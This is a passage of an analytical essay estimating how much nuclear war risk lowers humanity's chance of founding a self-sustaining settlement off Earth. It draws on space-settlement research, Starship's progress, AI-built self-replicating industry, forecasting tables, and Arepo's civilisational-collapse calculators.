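Armstrong and Sandberg say their two weakest assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. For a slower, uranium-powered probe, they assume the reactor extracts 90% of the possible energy. At 50%, which they think current designs could exceed, the probe would be about 100 times heavier by their formula, and the launch would take two days instead of half an hour. Ten times more dust would ruin the fastest version of the plan, because humanity would have to send about 700 trillion probes to each of the farthest galaxies to expect one to arrive. At 80% of the speed of light,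 a thousand would be enough. Even if every replicator weighed 500 tonnes, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, which is very short on a galactic timescale.

The conclusion therefore holds even if the engineering estimates contain large errors, but it gives little indication of dates. The six hours cover only the launch. Before that, people would need self-replicating machines, AI able to run them and fully automated mining and manufacturing, as well as launchers and rockets far beyond any that exist. Armstrong and Sandberg justify these by assuming that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They call replicators and AI plausible "over the next few millennia". They also accept that checking a design against known physics is much easier than estimating when, or whether, anyone could build it. Their summary adds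 the condition "should we want to".

A nuclear war that destroyed industry before the first replicator existed would stop the plan, just as it would stop a Moon base. Becoming independent of Earth before such a war would take something much more modest, a town that could survive after its suppliers were gone.

### How many people it takes

The lowest published estimate of the smallest viable settlement is 22 people. Anamaria Berea and colleagues got that figure in 2023 by simulating a mining outpost on Mars that received regular supplies from Earth, so the outpost would not be self-sustaining.

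Estimates based on genetics are larger. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that a crew starting with 98 people could complete a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest star without harmful inbreeding, if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, so that the population could also keep its genetic diversity and recover from a disaster. Neither estimate takes into account whether so few people could make what they needed.

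In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a settlement would need at least 110 people to survive. He compared the hours that settlers could work with the hours they would need to produce everything they used. Larger groups do better because one person can maintain an air system for everyone. The estimate rests on guesses about how long each task takes on a planet where nobody has ever worked. It also assumes a simple way of life, which is hard to combine with living in a sealed building whose occupants would die if the pumps stopped.

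At the other extreme, the novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology takes at least 100 million people and perhaps a billion. Many of those people make things that a settlement could do without. Still, no country on Earth makes everything it uses. North Korea, which has tried harder than most to be self-sufficient, has about 26 million people and breathable air but still imports oil and machinery.

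Electronics would be the hardest things for a settlement to make. A machine that prints the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A settlement could make do with much cruder chips, like those of the 1970s. In 2021 a student named Sam Zeloof made one with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. But he used second-hand equipment and purified materials that a large industry had already produced, and a settlement would have to make those too. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has long said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people. This is also a guess, though a sensible one that falls between Salotti's figure and Stross's.

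### Air, radiation and children

A settlement must recycle its air, water and waste indefinitely, or use local materials to replace what it loses. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water, but all its food comes from Earth. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass complex in Arizona. They grew most of their food and lost a lot of weight. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after sixteen months the managers had to pump more in. Chinese volunteers did better in 2017 and 2018, when they lived for 370 days in a sealed laboratory in Beijing that recycled about 98% of its materials.

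Mars could supply the missing 2%, since it has ice and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide with a little nitrogen. The Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen outside its polar ice, and nobody knows how much of either that ice holds. A town on the Moon would be easier to build than one on Mars because help is three days away, but harder to make independent.

Radiation is a problem engineers know how to handle. NASA's Curiosity rover measured a daily dose on the surface of Mars about 100 times the average natural dose on Earth. A person living in the open would exceed NASA's career limit for astronauts in about two and a half years. A few metres of soil overhead would remove most of the danger, so settlers would live largely underground.

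Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. The Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's and Mars's is 38%. Nobody has spent more than about three days in lunar gravity, and people have experienced Martian gravity only for seconds at a time, in diving aircraft. Japanese researchers kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the space station and found that it prevented their muscles from wasting but didn't stop the muscle fibres from changing type. Mouse embryos have also developed through their first few days in orbit, but no mammal is known to have been conceived, born and raised in space. If low gravity harms children, settlers could live in a rotating habitat instead. One with a radius of about 220 metres, turning twice a minute, would simulate Earth's gravity but add greatly to the cost.

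### *A City on Mars* and its opponents

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, were enthusiastic about space settlement when they began *A City on Mars* (2023) but became sceptical while writing it. They concluded that the unsolved problems are mostly in biology and law, although public attention goes to rockets. They think research on reproduction and closed ecosystems should come first, possibly for many decades. They think settlers should then go in large numbers, because a small settlement would be dangerous for its children. They also reject Mars as a refuge, because even an Earth damaged by nuclear war would be far easier to live on.

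That last point is right about comfort, but a refuge off Earth matters only if nobody on Earth survives, and in that case the alternative is human extinction.

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who has campaigned for sending people to Mars since the 1990s, gives the opposite view in *The New World on Mars*, which appeared a few months later. He argues that Mars has all the raw materials of an industrial society, and that settlers could import light, complicated goods such as chips for a long time while they learned to make heavy, simple ones. They would pay for these imports by selling inventions, since a shortage of workers would push them to invent machines. This is a believable way for a town to grow, but because chips come last in Zubrin's plan, the town would depend on Earth for decades.

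The Weinersmiths have the stronger argument that research should come before settlement. Researchers could learn much of what people need to know about low gravity from mice in a rotating satellite, for a tiny fraction of the price of a town. Enthusiasts can fairly reply that governments have had fifty years to do this research and have barely started, so it may only happen once somebody is about to go.

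### What the rockets can do

Starship, which SpaceX is building to carry people and cargo to the Moon and Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught its upper stage as it returned from orbit (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the Gulf of Mexico after a fuel-system alarm (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). Catching both stages and quickly flying them again would cut the cost of reaching orbit, which every plan for a large settlement requires.

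Starship still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026). The most important is refuelling. The ship uses most of its fuel to reach orbit, so other Starships have to bring it more. Nobody yet knows how many of these flights a Moon landing will take, and the refuelling ships will have to meet it in two separate orbits (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*).

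NASA plans to test Starship and Blue Origin's rival lander in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. It will choose between the landers when tests show which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). It also wants a permanent human presence on the Moon by 2032 (ABC News, *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans*, 2026). China plans to land two people on the Moon before 2030, launching the crew and the lander on separate rockets (Fan and Li, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, 2026). Its chief lunar designer, Wang Xiang, wants a prolonged survey of the Moon before anyone tries to use its resources (Global Times, *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing*, 2026). None of these plans includes a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.

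In February 2026 Elon Musk moved SpaceX's priority from Mars to the Moon, where he thought a city might take less than 10 years to build, compared with more than 20 on Mars. He now hopes to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

In 2017 Musk planned to send people to Mars in 2024. Hu (2026), in *马斯克：SpaceX有望2028年实现无人登月*, recalls that in 2020 Musk was confident they would land by the end of 2026. SpaceX later told investors that it would land an uncrewed ship on the Moon by March 2027, and Musk now says 2028. So in 2020 he expected people on Mars within six years, and at the end of 2026 he expects the first uncrewed ship to get there in five or six years. Musk admits that he may be late but says that he delivers. Starship's catch is a reason to believe that he delivers,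 but his record is a reason to add at least a decade to any date he gives for Mars.

A million-person city also needs far more flights than anyone has ever made. Musk has spoken of sending about a million tonnes of cargo, which would take 10,000 landings at 100 tonnes per ship. If each ship needed ten refuelling flights, the total would be 110,000 launches, or 15 a day for 20 years. The world made roughly 300 orbital launches in 2025.

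### Forecasts of independence

Hardly anyone has forecast the date of a self-sustaining settlement as carefully as people have forecast nuclear war. Musk said in 2016 that a fully self-sustaining city on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship, which gives roughly 2071 to 2132 if the first ship lands in 2031 or 2032. In 2024 he shortened his estimate to about 20 years. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, only about a third of Americans expected people to have built colonies on other planets by 2068, even though the question did not require the colonies to be independent.

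Jonathan Jiang and colleagues (2021) projected the dates of future crewed missions from NASA's past budgets and the growth of research. They put the first crewed flight to the asteroid belt between 2071 and 2087 and the first to Jupiter's moons between 2101 and 2121. These missions would be visits, and at that pace a settlement that needed nothing from Earth would come in the 2200s or later. Wiblin's thousand years for many habitats on varied orbits and Armstrong and Sandberg's few millennia for replicators are even looser estimates, closer to upper limits than to predictions.

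A simple calculation shows roughly how fast people could settle Mars without much better machines. Suppose the first families arrive in the 2040s, and by 2060 doctors know their children are healthy and 1,000 people live there. If the population then grows by 10% a year, mostly through immigration, it reaches a million in 72 years, in the early 2130s. At 5% a year it takes 142 years, until about 2200. Every step would have to go well, and funding would have to continue throughout. If progress continues at roughly its present pace, a fair estimate for the first self-sustaining settlement is one to three centuries from now, with a real possibility that it never happens.

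### Factories that copy themselves

A growing number of people expect technological progress to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that huge numbers of AI systems doing research could achieve a century of technological progress within a decade. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar extend this to physical industry, estimating that once AI can do all the thinking, robot factories built with today's physical technology could copy themselves completely about once a year. In the optimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, people are settling the solar system around 2030. According to Hu, Musk told an interviewer in December 2026 that AI can already improve itself and that the world will probably have billions of humanoid robots.

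*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, applies the idea to space. A colony of people has to carry life support, doctors, heavy shielding and a working society, while machines can be small and slow and wait for centuries, and many can fail if there are enough others. They can also carry frozen embryos and instructions for making living things. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach 1% of the speed of light, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space in nine hours. At that speed, it would take 10,000 years to cross 100 light years. In his proposal, the machines need to repair each other and make most of their own parts, but not copy themselves completely.

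Robots could build a settlement before anyone moved in. Suppose one Starship delivers 100 tonnes of machinery that can double itself. After 20 doublings, it would total about 100 million tonnes, or 100 tonnes for each of a million residents. If the machinery arrived in 2035, it would reach that mass in 2055 by doubling every year, or in 2095 by doubling every three years, both well before the 2130s.

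The calculation depends heavily on how much the machines cannot make. If 1% of the finished town's weight had to come from Earth, that would be a million tonnes of imports, or 10,000 Starship loads again. The last 1% would probably be chips and other delicate parts, so robots that copy themselves almost completely would make everything else cheap but would not solve the hardest part of independence.

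Other limits are physical or social. Fuel-efficient trips to Mars are possible only once every 26 months, so a design that fails there delays the work by about two years. A closed ecosystem takes years to show whether it is stable. Children born in low gravity would need about twenty years to grow up, and AI cannot shorten that, although better biology might let researchers predict the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue more generally that new technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, especially where mistakes can kill people.

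Companies have started on some of what living independently of Earth would require. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a factory that they say will eventually make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 80% of them for use in orbit. SpaceX also plans to make solar panels on the Moon and launch satellites from there with an electromagnetic track. Ivliev treats these as ambitions that depend on chip supply, launch rates, regulators and profit. They are useful evidence that rich companies want industry in space, but weak evidence of when they will have it.

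AI makes a self-sustaining settlement before 2100 a serious possibility, whereas the slower calculation made it very unlikely. The dates in the 2050s depend on machines that can build copies of themselves from raw rock. Sceptics can reasonably point out that no machine has yet done this even on Earth, where air is plentiful and a technician is nearby.

### Who would pay for independence

Self-sufficiency is expensive and brings no benefit in ordinary years. A town that can import a kilogram of chips has no commercial reason to build a chip industry. People have lived in Antarctica all year round since 1904, and the stations there still import nearly all their food and fuel, which is acceptable because supply ships keep arriving.

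The current motives for funding spaceflight do not require independence from Earth either. The United States went to the Moon out of rivalry with the Soviet Union. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4% during that race and fell after the United States won. Rivalry with China may well lead the United States to pay for landings and a base. Businesses might pay for much more if computing in orbit turns out to be profitable. But a lunar factory that makes satellites for customers on Earth would use robots rather than human workers, and it would shut down if its customers disappeared.

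Protecting humanity from extinction is the only motive that directly requires independence from Earth, though each country would rather leave the cost to others. Musk gives this reason for wanting a city on Mars, and he is rich enough to act on it, but his company's turn to the Moon shows how easily nearer goals can displace it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports a proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov that civilisations may hand such decisions to AI, which would have no reason to expand for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that a rational planner would still keep copies of life and knowledge elsewhere as protection against disaster.

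Armstrong and Sandberg, like Hanson, think a few willing people would be enough. These might be space societies, certain religious groups, philosophers who want as many happy lives as possible, or people escaping a government. Cheap energy and automation would let smaller and smaller groups afford it. On this view, the main obstacle is cost rather than motive, and robot factories matter more because they make independence cheaper than because they make it quicker.

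Settlers would have the strongest reason to pay for independence, because their medicines would come from a planet with 12,000 nuclear warheads. They would notice each crisis on Earth, and a bad one might persuade them to start making their own medicines. Peace would then have to last until they could do so.

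## The combined chance, worked through with numbers

One short formula combines the forecasts of nuclear war, the research on recovery and the estimates of how long settlement will take. Let S be the chance that no nuclear catastrophe happens before people have a self-sustaining settlement. Let k be the chance of becoming spacefaring after such a war, as a fraction of the chance without one. If a war made no difference, k would be 1, and if it always ended the effort, k would be 0. Let F be the chance that humanity would become spacefaring if no nuclear catastrophe ever happened. F covers everything else that could go wrong, from engineered diseases to lack of interest. Then

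P(spacefaring) = F × [S + (1 − S) × k]

The first term in the bracket covers worlds without a nuclear catastrophe, and the second covers worlds with one, where the prospects fall to a fraction k of what they would otherwise be.

### How long the peace has to last

S depends on the yearly risk and the length of the wait. The table uses yearly risks of 0.05% (the superforecasters' estimate), 0.25% (close to the median expert's) and 1% (Hellman's). A wait of 50 years would probably require machines that copy themselves, while a wait of 100 to 300 years is based on progress continuing at roughly its present pace.

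| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in 50 years | In 100 years | In 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| 0.25% | 88% | 78% | 47% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |

With a risk of 0.25% a year, a wait of 100 years and a k of 0.5, the bracket is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5, or 0.89, so there is an 11% chance that war closes off the future in space. If F is 50%, humanity's chance of becoming spacefaring falls from 50% to about 44%. Nuclear risk does lower the chance, but the effect is moderate.

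The claim that war is more likely to close off that future than humanity is to reach it is true only if 11% is more than 89% of F, so F has to be below about 12%. Anyone who believes the claim on these numbers must think humanity would have less than one chance in eight of ever living independently of Earth, even if nuclear peace were guaranteed.

One could instead compare how much of the chance of a spacefaring future war removes with how much it leaves. F then cancels out, and war removes more than it leaves only if (1 − S) × (1 − k) is above one half. If k is 0.5, that can't happen, however likely war is.

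### Changing one number at a time

Each row after the first changes one input of the worked case.

| Yearly risk | Wait | k | Chance that war closes off the future | War is more likely than a spacefaring future if F is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 100 years | 0.5 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.05% | 100 years | 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.5 | 32% | 46% |
| 0.25% | 50 years | 0.5 | 5.9% | 6.2% |
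| 0.25% | 300 years | 0.5 | 26% | 36% |
| 0.25% | 100 years | 0.9 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.25% | 100 years | 0.1 | 20% | 25% |

When the total risk is small, halving the yearly risk, the wait or (1 − k) roughly halves the combined chance, and building a settlement a year sooner lowers it about as much as a year of peace would. The combined chance is 0.25% if all three inputs take the most optimistic values in the table and 86% if they take the most pessimistic. In the pessimistic case, the comparative claim is true whatever F is.

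The choice of k should account for the many nuclear catastrophes that would leave most of the world's industry standing. Suppose one nuclear catastrophe in three causes a collapse that halves humanity's prospects, and the other two cut them by 5%. The average k is then 0.8, and the chance in the worked case falls from 11% to about 4%.

k also has to allow for later wars, because S covers only the first. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a simple model in which disasters arrive at a steady rate λ and each has a probability p of killing everyone. Survivors repopulate before the next disaster, and the chance of surviving for t years is

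e^(−pλt)

The same formula works if p is the chance that a war prevents humanity from ever becoming spacefaring. With p at 0.5, the result in the worked case barely changes, from 88.9% to 88.2%. But with a 1% annual chance of war over 300 years, about three wars are likely. The chance that humanity can still become spacefaring is then 22%, compared with 52% if only the first war is counted.

In the simulations by Blanco and colleagues, the use and recovery of resources usually mattered more than varying the yearly risk of a disaster between 0 and 0.5%, except in a high-technology future where that risk was already 0.5%. The simulations do not track whether anyone reaches space, so they support only the general point that k deserves as much attention as the yearly risk.

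### A risk that does not stay the same

The tables use a constant yearly risk. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that at a 1% yearly risk, humanity could expect to last about a century, although it could have billions of years. This estimate assumes that every nuclear war would end humanity and that today's risk is permanent.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a formula for a falling risk. If the risk shrinks each year to a fraction b of what it was, the total risk over an infinite future equals that of a limited number of years at the starting rate:

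y = 1/(1 − b)

If the annual risk starts at 0.25% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, b is 0.99 and y is 100 years. The chance of never having a nuclear catastrophe is then 78%, the same as the chance of avoiding one for a century at a constant 0.25% a year. The wait for a settlement would matter much less, because most of the danger would come early.

Uncertainty about the annual rate matters more the longer the wait. Someone who gave equal weight to rates of 0.05%, 0.25% and 1% would get a 70% chance of a century without a catastrophe, compared with 65% at the average rate of 0.43%. Over 300 years, those chances fall to 46% and 27%.

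The risk will also rise and fall with events. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In the worked case, doubling the yearly risk for ten years would raise the chance that war keeps humanity from ever becoming spacefaring from 11% to 12%. A decade of higher risk therefore adds little unless it makes the risk many times higher or raises it permanently.

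The experts also considered six policies, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an announcement of a seminar on the survey, calls the communications system the most promising option. Respondents thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would matter less.

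Halving the risk from now on would lower the 11% to 5.9%, while waiting 50 years to halve it would lower it only to 8.6%. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* likewise argues that people should reduce what it calls state risks, meaning dangers that last as long as a situation does, as early as possible. But experts put the chance that governments would set up the communications network at only 15%, or 25% if someone spent $500 million on bringing it about.

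### What a second attempt would be like

A rebuilt civilisation might need longer to reach space than today's. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, by a writer who uses the name Arepo, compares coal, phosphorus and rich metal ores to the apples on one enormous tree that feeds a civilisation. Each generation builds taller ladders and picks the lowest apples left. If the civilisation falls and has to start again with short ladders, the low branches are already bare.

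Arepo calculates this with the usual formula, (1 − r)^N, where r is the yearly risk of collapse from any cause and N is the number of dangerous years. In one version, the dangerous period began in 1945 and lasts 155 years, of which 80 have passed. That length is based on a forecasting website whose users gave an independent Mars colony by 2100 about even odds. After a collapse, the next civilisation must get through a full dangerous period of its own, which is longer because resources are depleted.

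| Yearly risk of collapse | Today's civilisation gets through | The next one does, if its period is 1.4 times as long | If it is 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 80% | 54% |
| 0.3% | 80% | 52% | 16% |
| 1.6% | 30% | 3% | Almost 0% |

If the risk is 0.3% a year and the period is four times as long, the next civilisation's chance is only a fifth of today's. Even if resources were no scarcer, its chance would be 63%, compared with 80% today, because the survivors would have to face all 155 years again. These figures leave out third and later attempts, which would add something to the combined chance.

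The 1.6% row deserves little weight. It rests partly on Arepo's assumptions that Kennedy was right about the odds in 1962, that someone else in Petrov's position would have had an even chance of reporting an attack, and that their superiors would then have had an even chance of launching. The last probability is probably much too high, because Soviet forces were not ready to launch on a warning alone. Nobody has measured how much depletion would lengthen the period, and Arepo admits that it is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. Michael Dickens, commenting on the essay, agreed that the question was neglected but objected that the conclusion depends on the numbers. He still thought extinction mattered more than other catastrophes.

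### Arepo's calculators

Arepo had built two calculators that follow humanity through any number of collapses. The simpler one has seven states. Two are final: extinction, and an interstellar civilisation, which Arepo treats as safe. In the preindustrial state, people have lost the technology of the Industrial Revolution. In the industrial state, they have regained it but cannot yet destroy their civilisation. The present time of perils is the period since 1945, and a future time of perils is any later period in which people have weapons that could destroy their civilisation but have only one planet. In the multiplanetary state, humanity has at least two settlements that could each survive alone.

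The user enters the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. Arepo's illustrative inputs for the present are 46% for becoming multiplanetary, 5% for going straight to interstellar safety and 7% for extinction. The rest are setbacks: 21% for a smaller one that leads to a future time of perils, 14% for a fall to the industrial state and 7% for a fall to the preindustrial one. The odds are much worse from a future time of perils, with a 13% chance of becoming multiplanetary and a 22% chance of extinction.

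The chance of eventually becoming interstellar from any state is the average of the chances from the states that might come next, weighted by how likely each is. The calculator solves these equations together, because people can pass through the same state many times. Arepo's inputs give these results:

| Starting state | Chance of becoming interstellar | Loss compared with today, as a share of the loss from extinction |
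|---|---|---|
| Present time of perils | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Future time of perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.78 | −0.50 (a gain) |

The figure for the present is

0.05 + (0.46 × 0.78) + (0.21 × 0.28) + (0.14 × 0.27) + (0.07 × 0.23) = 0.52

Extinction would lose the whole 0.52, and a fall to the preindustrial state would lose 0.29, about half as much. The industrial state is hardly better than the preindustrial one, because Arepo expects people to recover industry fairly easily and to face the harder part afterwards, when they have dangerous weapons again.

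The k for each kind of setback is 1 minus its number in the last column. For a fall to the preindustrial state, k is 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the worked case. The match is not exact because Arepo's goal is an interstellar civilisation rather than a first settlement.

The fuller calculator has about 65 inputs. It divides each time of perils into years of technological progress, so a war or a depression can set people back ten years without causing a collapse. The risk rises as technology improves, falls as people found more settlements, and can increase with each new civilisation. Arepo ran a pessimistic version and an optimistic one. David Denkenberger, who co-founded the food research group ALLFED, supplied his own inputs.

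Grilo and two climate researchers in Potsdam were among those who tried the simple calculator. The last three rows below come from solving its equations with their inputs. The ratios in the last column use unrounded figures.

| Inputs | Interstellar from today | From a preindustrial state | k for that collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 52% | 23% | 0.44 |
| Arepo, full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 0.56 |
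| Arepo, full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 0.83 |
| Denkenberger, full calculator | 62% | 45% | 0.73 |
| Grilo | 98% | 96% | 0.98 |
| First climate researcher | 66% | 55% | 0.84 |
| Second climate researcher | 42% | 2% | 0.04 |

If every nuclear catastrophe caused a fall to the preindustrial state, the chance that war closes off the future in the worked case would be 0.5% with Grilo's k and 21% with the second climate researcher's. The difference between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts of war would produce a far smaller spread.

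Arepo says that the inputs are guesses and that nobody should take a single output too seriously. The guesses are written down because people who work only on preventing extinction already assume that smaller catastrophes do little lasting harm, and using a calculator requires them to put a number on that assumption. This is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't support the figure of 0.52. Anyone using the results should check which inputs change them most.

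The simple calculator also uses one set of odds for every future time of perils, although the third might be much harder to get through than the first. Neither calculator treats AI separately. Arepo thinks very capable AI would soon lead to extinction, lasting safety, or a world much like the present with one more dangerous tool. The first two would happen once or not at all, but the calculators spread the danger from AI over many years and repeat it after every collapse.

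### Grilo's objections

Grilo had praised Arepo's project but became much less optimistic about its value. He thinks the yearly chance of extinction from anything other than transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is astronomically low, and that full recovery is very likely. If the chance of one permanent collapse is tiny, the chance of two catastrophes in a row is the square of that number, so a model of repeated collapses describes events that almost never happen. He would rather judge projects by ordinary measures such as lives saved per dollar.

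Arepo replied that he distrusts exact probabilities for events about which there is almost no information, and that a very low risk of extinction is compatible with a large loss. Survivors might regain modern technology easily and then spend thousands of years with dangerous biotechnology before they could afford to reach the Moon. The squaring argument works if a first collapse is as unlikely as Grilo thinks, but with a yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe of 0.1–0.3%, a first collapse could be unlikely without being negligible. And k describes what happens after a collapse, so a low chance of a first collapse doesn't make the recovery any more likely to last.

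Grilo went further and argued that even human extinction might not be final. After a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, he supposed that another intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, and that it would have a billion years in which to do so. The chance that none would appear is then

e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05%

Arepo thinks the Earth may stay suitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. The chance that no new intelligent species appears rises to about 2% with 500 million years and 47% with 100 million. He adds that human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident, so the average wait could be far longer than 132 million years. A new species that reached the stars might matter a great deal, but it would not count as humanity becoming spacefaring, so it adds nothing to k.
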